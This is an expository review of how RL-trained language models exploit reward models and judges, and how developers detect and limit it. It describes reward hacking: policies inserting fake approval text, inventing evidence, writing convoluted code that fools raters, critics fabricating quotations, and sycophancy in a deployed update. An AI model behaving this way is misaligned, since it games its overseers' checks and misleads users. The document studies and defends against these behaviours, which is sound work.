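The first failure was found earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and trained policies against it with PPO and a KL penalty. To find out how far they could optimize against an early version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the summaries the original posters had written.

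Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization. With more optimization, human preference fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. KL penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting policy, and the series went to at least 250. Summaries at that distance still gave the rough gist of the post, but the researchers describe them as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies.

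The final policies used later reward models and stayed at divergences of 18 and 14. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to those written by the original authors 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the larger policy's summaries about 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after a correction for length.

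Stiennon and colleagues also measured the larger reward model's agreement with humans before and after policy training, using pairs in which both summaries came from the same policy.

| Source of the summaries | Reward model agrees with a labeler | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B policy before training | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B policy before training | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B policy after training | 62.3% | 60.4% |

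Agreement fell by about 7 points after training, but the labelers also agreed less with one another, probably because the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. The 60.4 figure is uncertain by about 6 points. In every row, the reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as a second labeler did. A developer who saw only the 62.3 figure might conclude that the judge had failed, even though people strongly preferred the policy trained with it.

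ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, did worse. It agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from policies trained only by imitation. Agreement fell to about 50 percent, or chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. When the researchers used ROUGE as the judge in best-of-n, human preference peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward models.

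Some of the reward models' biases were visible before any policy exploited them. When a person improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model preferred the new version 89 percent of the time, the same rate as human evaluators. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people. The smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. More than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, so the model had probably learned that good summaries end with a request for help.

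### Human labels and simulated labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could replace human labelers. Crowdworkers and 13 simulated annotators, each an OpenAI model given a different prompt, compared a small model's responses to everyday instructions. The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66 percent).

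When crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, policies improved and then got worse as the reward model's score rose. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. Best-of-n did best at an n of about 16, but its reported win rate was about 51 percent at both 16 and 1,024, so any decline was slight.

Using a single GPT-4 prompt for both the labels and the final verdicts gave misleading results, because it hid any errors the prompt made. The win rate never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although human raters did not find it much better.

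Dubois and colleagues had to add noise to reproduce the decline, so they reversed a random 25 percent of the simulated labels before training the reward model. In tests with best-of-n, the decline appeared at reversal rates of 25 and 35 percent but not at 0 or 17.5 percent, and the noise contributed more to it than the variety of annotators. They suspect that overoptimization with human labels is also partly due to noise, since crowdworkers are inconsistent with one another and with themselves.

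The earlier result that random errors are fairly harmless concerned errors in the judge's verdicts, whereas here the random errors were in the labels. A reward model fitted to noisy labels gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so a policy can learn to exploit the error. Noisy labels also carry less information. For close comparisons, 10,000 labels with a quarter reversed are about as informative as 2,500 clean ones.

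Dubois and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare policies trained on different labels with Davinci003, an OpenAI model that served as a fixed opponent.

| Labels behind the PPO policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |

The last row is a clear example of the first failure. According to the simulated annotators, with no labels reversed, PPO had raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. People saw no improvement. The added noise was probably a large part of the reason, but the policy also had a KL penalty ten times weaker than the one trained on human labels. (The two penalties aren't strictly comparable, because the reward models may use different scales.)

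AlpacaFarm is known for a rank correlation of 0.98 between its results and human ones across 11 systems. For the methods the researchers trained themselves, that figure compares two different policies, one trained and judged in simulation and the other trained and judged by people. It shows that developers can use the simulation to choose a training method, but people could still see no gain in the best policy trained in simulation.

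Even where raters saw a gain, it is unclear what they were rewarding. Crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62 percent of the time, and PPO on their labels made responses more than twice as long. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy answered in one sentence that the German people had. The policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that mentioned "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", though Bismarck was chancellor and never mayor. Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether training improved factual accuracy.

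### Raters who approve of wrong answers

The second failure appeared before 2020, in an earlier project on learning from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in that project gave high marks to summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. In response, they trained their labelers closely. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the 73 percent among the researchers themselves. Training labelers this way works when the researchers can recognize a good response, but harder tasks require someone who knows the right answer.

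Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 raters, who had experience in reading and question answering, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second, a policy wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

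The researchers trained one question-answering policy against a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, and another against a reward model built from people's verdicts on arguments for answers. For programming, they first observed that their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34.

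Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

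In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount. If correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs.

Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The trained policy's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters could no longer find the mistake by reading and had to rely on tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the starting policy's program passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater tried, while the trained policy's program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests but every test the rater wrote. On the reading questions, both the starting and trained policies invented evidence, but the trained policies did so more convincingly,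 with made-up statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and raters approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the ordinary training. So the change came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A perfect copy of the raters

The programming reward, which used two simple tests, was in effect a well-validated judge. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters. True correctness was a worse predictor of the raters' verdicts, with a correlation of only 0.49.

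A judge that reproduced every rater's verdict would have 100 percent agreement with the raters, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. On the reading questions in the second row of the table, it would have judged 57 percent of the starting policy's answers correctly and 41.5 percent of the trained policy's.

Training against such a judge would eventually favour wrong answers. If about half of the answers are correct, as guessing would produce with two options, an error rate of 42.9 percent means that raters approved correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. At 58.5 percent, they approved correct answers about 17 points less often. That difference is the J of Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which bad responses come to dominate once J is negative. (Raters could also answer that they were unsure, which counted as not approving.)

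High agreement with raters also leaves a wide range of possible accuracy. If a judge agrees with raters on a share A of pass/fail verdicts, and the raters are right on a share R, the judge's accuracy can be anywhere from A + R − 1 to 1 − |A − R|. The programming raters judged 68.7 percent of the starting policy's programs correctly. A judge that agreed with them 90 percent of the time could have an accuracy between 58.7 and 78.7 percent, while one that copied them exactly would have an accuracy of 68.7 percent. The first judge is more accurate than the copy if it disagrees with the raters mainly where they are wrong, but a check against the same raters would count each of those corrections as an error.

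### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and found that during training it cut the reading passages so short that about 87 percent of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the passage. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound right. The released starting policy chose answer B 88.5 percent of the time, and after training, the copies that the critics trained themselves almost always gave the same letter.

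They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell, but it stayed close to chance.

This is strong evidence that the original setup exaggerates how readily ordinary training produces misleading policies. The human measurements still stand, since the raters had the passage and were still fooled. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. In programming, they found a milder version of the problem. About a third of the task descriptions in that experiment were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code. They accept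 that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The remaining, narrower result is that a policy can learn to fool human raters when the judge cannot check the answer, and the raters' increased approval then looks just like progress. Judges without an answer key or the source documents are common enough for this to matter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind also reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

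OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations before release, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming, chat and personality, generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that the small share of users who received the new model liked it. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy.

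Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

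The episode is therefore only partly an example of a validated judge failing. Part of the reward came from people's own reactions, OpenAI published no agreement figure for any judge, and several changes happened at once. It is more like the experiment with misled raters than the summaries. The people who tried the responses liked them, and a check that asked similar people for similar reactions could not reveal the problem.

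OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a testing phase that users could opt into and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

### Recent checks with people

More recent human ratings of trained policies are mostly favourable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans that a model wrote before and after training with rubric rewards. They preferred the later plans in 70 percent of their verdicts and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the earlier plans. However, they often counted a rubric criterion as met when a plan addressed it imperfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error in their judges, so these experts might not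 notice if a policy had learned to exploit it.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports human and model judgments of the same response pairs. By majority vote, four language models preferred the trained policy's response in 63.3 percent of cases and the original policy's in 13.3 percent. Human majorities preferred the trained policy's response in 50.7 percent and the original's in 8.7 percent, with many more ties. Excluding ties, people favoured the trained policy 85 percent of the time and the models 83 percent. The raters were few and not experts, but their judgments give no sign that the trained policy fooled the models.

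In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 responses from a policy trained with a method meant to prevent reward hacking. One preferred the policy's response to a reference response 70.0 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent, while GPT-5-nano, the usual evaluator, chose it 68.5 percent of the time. The sample mixed responses from every stage of training, so good results from early in training could hide poor results later.

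None of these three comparisons measures human preference at successive stages of training, as Stiennon and colleagues did across different penalty strengths, so none could show preference rising and then falling. Such measurements are affordable for simple tasks. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people rate one policy on 805 instructions, so rating 20 checkpoints would have cost under $5,000. The cost rises quickly when raters need expertise and time. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for each verdict on a program, and many of those verdicts were still wrong.

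A cheaper approach is to have people check the judge on the trained policy's own responses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this for a judge that scored how harmful responses were. Three of the researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model or training step each came from. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.79 between the judge and the other raters, compared with 0.81 for a human rater. The judge tended to score some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

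## Keeping a judge reliable while the policy trains

An agreement figure applies to the responses used to measure it, so the most direct remedy is to measure agreement again as the policy changes. Developers can also change the training so that the judge's mistakes are harder to exploit. Researchers have tried both, usually with partial success.

### Repeating the check

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that a fixed judge preferred, and compared the judge's scores with human ratings at ten checkpoints. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. An alarm that responded to unusually large drops typically went off three checkpoints before the model's win rate with human raters fell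 below 50 percent.

If a judge overrates every response from late in training by the same amount, its correlation with the true ratings on those responses doesn't change. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test that detects this error. They use a small labelled sample to estimate the true rating that each judge score usually corresponds to. For every new policy, they label another small sample and check whether its average rating differs from the average predicted from the judge's scores. If it does, the developer has to recalibrate or stop reporting the judge's figures for that policy.

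On about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 as the reference evaluator, the calibration held for three new policies. It failed for a fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful, overrating it by 0.31 on average. None of these policies had been trained against the judge, which would be a harder test. The average can also be right when large errors in both directions cancel out.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked a judge against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote while training on mathematics problems. The judge outputs the probability that a solution is correct, so about 80 percent of the solutions it rates at 0.8 should be right. Its probabilities were off by an average of 7 percentage points, half the error of an ordinary judge built from the same model. After 100 steps, the policy solved 76.8 percent of the test problems,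 up from 72.2 percent and level with a policy trained on the answer key.

In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave responses an average 28 percent probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. A judge can therefore be overconfident on hard prompts even when its overall figure is good. The runs were short, and the judge, which the researchers' own company built, was about fifteen times the policy's size.

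### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep the judge accurate instead of only watching it fail. The policy in their mathematics experiment was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen throughout training. To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1:

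MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN counts the wrong solutions it rejects. FP counts the wrong solutions it accepts, and FN counts the correct solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the wrong ones. It is right 84 percent of the time, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. If the judge later accepts 693 of the correct solutions and 240 of the wrong ones, it is right 75 percent of the time, but its MCC is only 0.35. Accuracy falls less because most of the solutions are correct.

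In ordinary training, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The policy learned to add text posing as the judge or a critic who had approved the solution. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of responses contained such text. In one puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters, the policy wrongly assumed that the last letter would be the first typed after lunch. It filled the rest of its solution with invented approval, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer. The judge's written assessments also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

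The debate version makes the critic real. One policy plays both roles, which the researchers call Alice and Bob, with different prompts:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether Alice's answer is correct. It votes eight times.
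4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's is the share against. With six votes in favour, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

A longer version lets Alice reply to the critique before the judge votes. Training updates the policy in both roles, but Kenton and colleagues would deploy only Alice's first response. Bob's critiques are meant to make undeserved reward harder to get, even if some of them are unfair.

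With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in ordinary training and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy then levelled off instead of falling. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and is likely to train past that point.

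The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the policy may simply have taken longer to reach the point of decline. But a slower run along the same path would have had the same peak, so the higher peak suggests that debate changed more than the speed of training. The estimated probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.9 percent, which is too high because the estimate treats several answers to the same question as independent.

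### When the critic fools the judge

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew long, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge gave too much weight to length. Accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalized critiques above a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and training became stable. But the limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

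Even short critiques were often poor. Bob pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capitals. Under the usual prompt, Bob was supposed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but late in training Bob rarely did so, because only votes against Alice earned a reward.

An extra turn of debate helped when the judge was weaker but made no difference with the stronger judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

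Two simpler changes made the results worse. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when the policy had to write in short numbered steps.

Debate can catch errors that a critic can find and explain briefly to a judge that can follow the explanation. It misses errors that the judge can't recognize even when the critic points them out. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which debate made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Nobody yet knows how well debate works for essays or advice, where the judge has no definite answer to check against.

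### Leaving out part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues left the judge unchanged but varied which rubric criteria counted toward the reward. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a new random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The rewards for all 16 responses to a prompt use the same criteria, so they remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

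Randomly leaving out criteria is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal for the response that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven explanation.

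They used the same judge and reference evaluator as in their runs without dropout. The reference evaluator costs at least 20 times as much per token as the judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the best score.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half left out | Science, full rubric | Science, about half left out |
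|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Late gap between judge and reference | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Late false credit | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Without dropout of rubric criteria, the gap between the judge's and the reference evaluator's medical scores grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. Dropout barely changed the best score but reduced the later decline. On science questions, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

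The policies still exploited the judge. Dropout doesn't correct the judge's verdicts, so a judge that is lenient about every criterion stays lenient about those that remain. Dropout also can't add criteria that the rubric omits.

Similar criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, a trick can still earn reward from another. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raised reference scores late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

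Most of these gains come from single runs. Only one setting had two runs of independent dropout, and their late scores were 23.1 and 26.2. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.9-point gain in medicine in the table, but less than half the 7-point gain in science.

A fixed bias in either evaluator can't explain why the reference score fell late in training while the judge's score rose. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference evaluator's errors could change with the policy, for example if it marked answers down for a harmless new style that the policy was adopting. The empty templates in the late answers make that explanation less likely.

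### New labels and more judges

Fresh human labels can improve the judge as well as test it. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses may not lead to the best policy. Labels on the current policy's responses address this problem, and they can correct judge mistakes that didn't matter when training began. But the retrained judge will still copy its raters' mistakes.

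A retrained or updated judge also needs to be checked again, on responses that nobody used to improve it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which studies judges that estimate how likely a response is to be harmful, recommends keeping the old pass threshold as long as it still meets the validation rule. For one updated judge, one or two examples would have shifted a newly chosen threshold to 0.86.

Using several judges is another common defence. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

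σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ),

where σ² is the variance of one judge's error. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier models, averaging three judges leaves 71 percent of the variance, and no number of similar judges can bring it below 56 percent. Afrin and Shihab note that earlier experiments got more benefit from reward models that differed before their final training than from ones that differed only in that last stage.

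*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy's gain in reward carries over to true quality if the reward is close enough to true quality on the starting policy's responses. It also derives how fast averaging reward models reduces the error, but averaging does not remove errors the models share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but training still collapsed, and the group's reward kept rising as accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. A group can also share a false rejection. Yue and Vance found that a jury of judges preserved a doubt its members shared, and the trained model learned to refuse the questions affected by that doubt.

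Cautious scoring treats disagreement between judges as a sign that a score may be wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes methods that lower the reward when the score is uncertain. For example, if three judges give a response 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so subtracting one standard deviation gives 4.2. A response that gets 7 from all three keeps its 7. This discourages responses that only some of the judges overrate, but a response that all three overrate at 9 gets no penalty. It may also discourage good but unusual responses. Disagreement is also an unreliable guide to which responses most need human labels. Afrin and Shihab cite a study in which labelling the responses that reward models disagreed about was no better than labelling random ones.

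### Deciding when to stop

A developer can save checkpoints and go back to the best one if quality rises and then falls. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. It wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs, but the runs were simulated, with curves modelled on the results of Gao and colleagues.

Noisy measurements make such a rule less dependable. Suppose quality is constant and each checkpoint's measurement has an independent random error. Four measurements in a row then have a 1 in 24 chance of coming out in descending order, which gives three consecutive declines. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one such run is about 47 percent. More labels per checkpoint would shrink the errors but not change these odds, because every ordering of the errors would still be equally likely. The rule should also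 require a minimum total drop.

Early stopping limits the damage when the evaluation can detect that the policy is getting worse. It doesn't help if the evaluation shares the judge's error, and it gives up any improvement that a better judge would have allowed. A signal that takes less work to collect, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, can suggest which checkpoints to examine, but human raters still have to confirm that the chosen one is better.

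### Stress tests

A stress test changes a response in a controlled way and looks at what happens to its score. Akter and colleagues make five versions of each response with a different format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or removing headings, while keeping the meaning and approximate length. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its main points. They then calculate

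(average score lost by changing the format) / (average score lost by changing the format + average score lost by changing the content).

If a response loses 0.30 points with a new format and 0.10 with new content, the ratio is 0.75. Their threshold is 0.6, so they would flag it. In one of their examples of a good summary, the losses were 0.08 and 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.35. (The ratio makes sense only if neither loss is negative.)

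They combined this test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, the combination found 79 percent of the cases where a model was exploiting the judge, and 74 percent of its alarms were correct. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of the two main methods found alone.

| Type of exploit | Stress test | Tracking correlation with human ratings |
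|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76 | 48 |
| Confident false claims | 14 | 70 |
| Flattering agreement | 12 | 67 |
| Invented citations | 18 | 71 |

The stress test misses invented citations because removing the bullet points leaves the citation in place and the score doesn't change. Correlation tracking finds more of these cases, but it needs human ratings. The stress test is a useful early warning for one kind of fault, but passing it is only weak evidence of honesty or accuracy.

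Other stress tests give the judge known tricks, such as an empty answer or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues found that how often the judge accepts each trick isn't enough to predict which one a policy will exploit, because the policy also has to produce it. They estimate how many times a trick is rewarded per training step by multiplying the number of responses by the share that contain the trick and the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and is accepted 60 percent of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. That makes it a greater risk than a trick that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time, which is rewarded about 2.3 times.

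This product, which the researchers call exposure, correctly identified the first trick to spread in all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited the judge. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 of them. But the researchers had deliberately taught the starting policies these tricks, and the calculation can't cover a trick that nobody has thought of. In some further runs, a second trick later replaced the first, so a developer should repeat the calculation with responses from the current policy.

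### An audit with 500 labels

Suppose a team is partway through training and can afford 500 human labels. Its judge outputs a probability that a response is acceptable and passes anything above 0.5. The original validation sample came from other models. The team could divide the labels as follows, with invented results:

| Labels | What raters see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random responses from the starting policy | Judge passes 60, raters pass 56, and they agree on 88 |
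| 150 | Random responses from the current policy | Judge passes 118, raters pass 96, and they agree on 120 |
| 100 | The current policy's highest-scored response out of 16 | Raters pass 65 |
| 50 | Current policy against starting policy | Raters prefer the current policy's response 34 times |
| 100 | Current policy against a checkpoint from halfway through the run | Raters prefer the current policy's response 38 times |

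Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote a response or how the judge scored it. Each prompt should appear only once in each row. The team should include both training prompts and new ones. Yue and Vance found that an exploit tied to a particular answer stays within the training set, while one tied to a form of answer spreads to new questions.

The first two rows repeat the agreement check. Agreement has fallen from 88 to 80 percent, but this could be chance because the samples are small and the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. The judge has probably become more lenient towards this policy. It passed 4 percentage points more of the starting policy's responses than the raters did, and it now passes 14.7 points more of the current policy's, an increase of 10.7 points with a margin of error of 9.5. The MCC has fallen from 0.76 to 0.56. Quality may still have improved, since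 raters pass 64 percent of the current policy's responses, compared with 56 percent before.

The third row shows where training is heading. The team has the policy write 16 responses to each of 100 prompts and labels only the one that the judge scores highest. Raters pass 65 percent of these, about the same as the 64 percent for random responses. This is a bad sign even with a margin of error of 12 points, because the judge's top-scoring responses should be clearly better than average. If they aren't, further training towards high scores probably won't improve quality much.

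These 100 labels are also the best chance of finding a rare flaw. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that always gets the top score. A random sample of 150 responses has a 14 percent chance of including such a response. The highest-scored responses come from a pool of 1,600, so they have about an 80 percent chance of including one.

The team must not add these responses to the random ones when it calculates agreement, because it chose them for their high scores. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a randomized audit can give an unbiased estimate without assuming anything about the judge's errors, but only if the auditors draw items independently and know each item's chance of selection. All five rows will also be misleading if the human raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one. In that case, the team would do better to buy fewer labels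 from people with more expertise or time.

The last two rows compare policies directly, which can reveal a fault that every current response shares. The current policy beats the starting policy in 68 percent of comparisons (±13 points), so training has helped. But it beats the halfway checkpoint in only 38 percent (±10 points), so the second half of training has probably made it worse. The halfway comparison gets twice as many labels because neighbouring checkpoints usually differ less, and because it determines which checkpoint the team should keep.

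Here the team should go back to the halfway checkpoint. Before resuming training, it should read the 26 random responses that the judge passed and the raters failed, along with the 35 top-scored responses that the raters failed, and look for a common fault. The team can use those examples to retrain the judge or revise its instructions, but it will need new labels to find out whether the revised judge is better.
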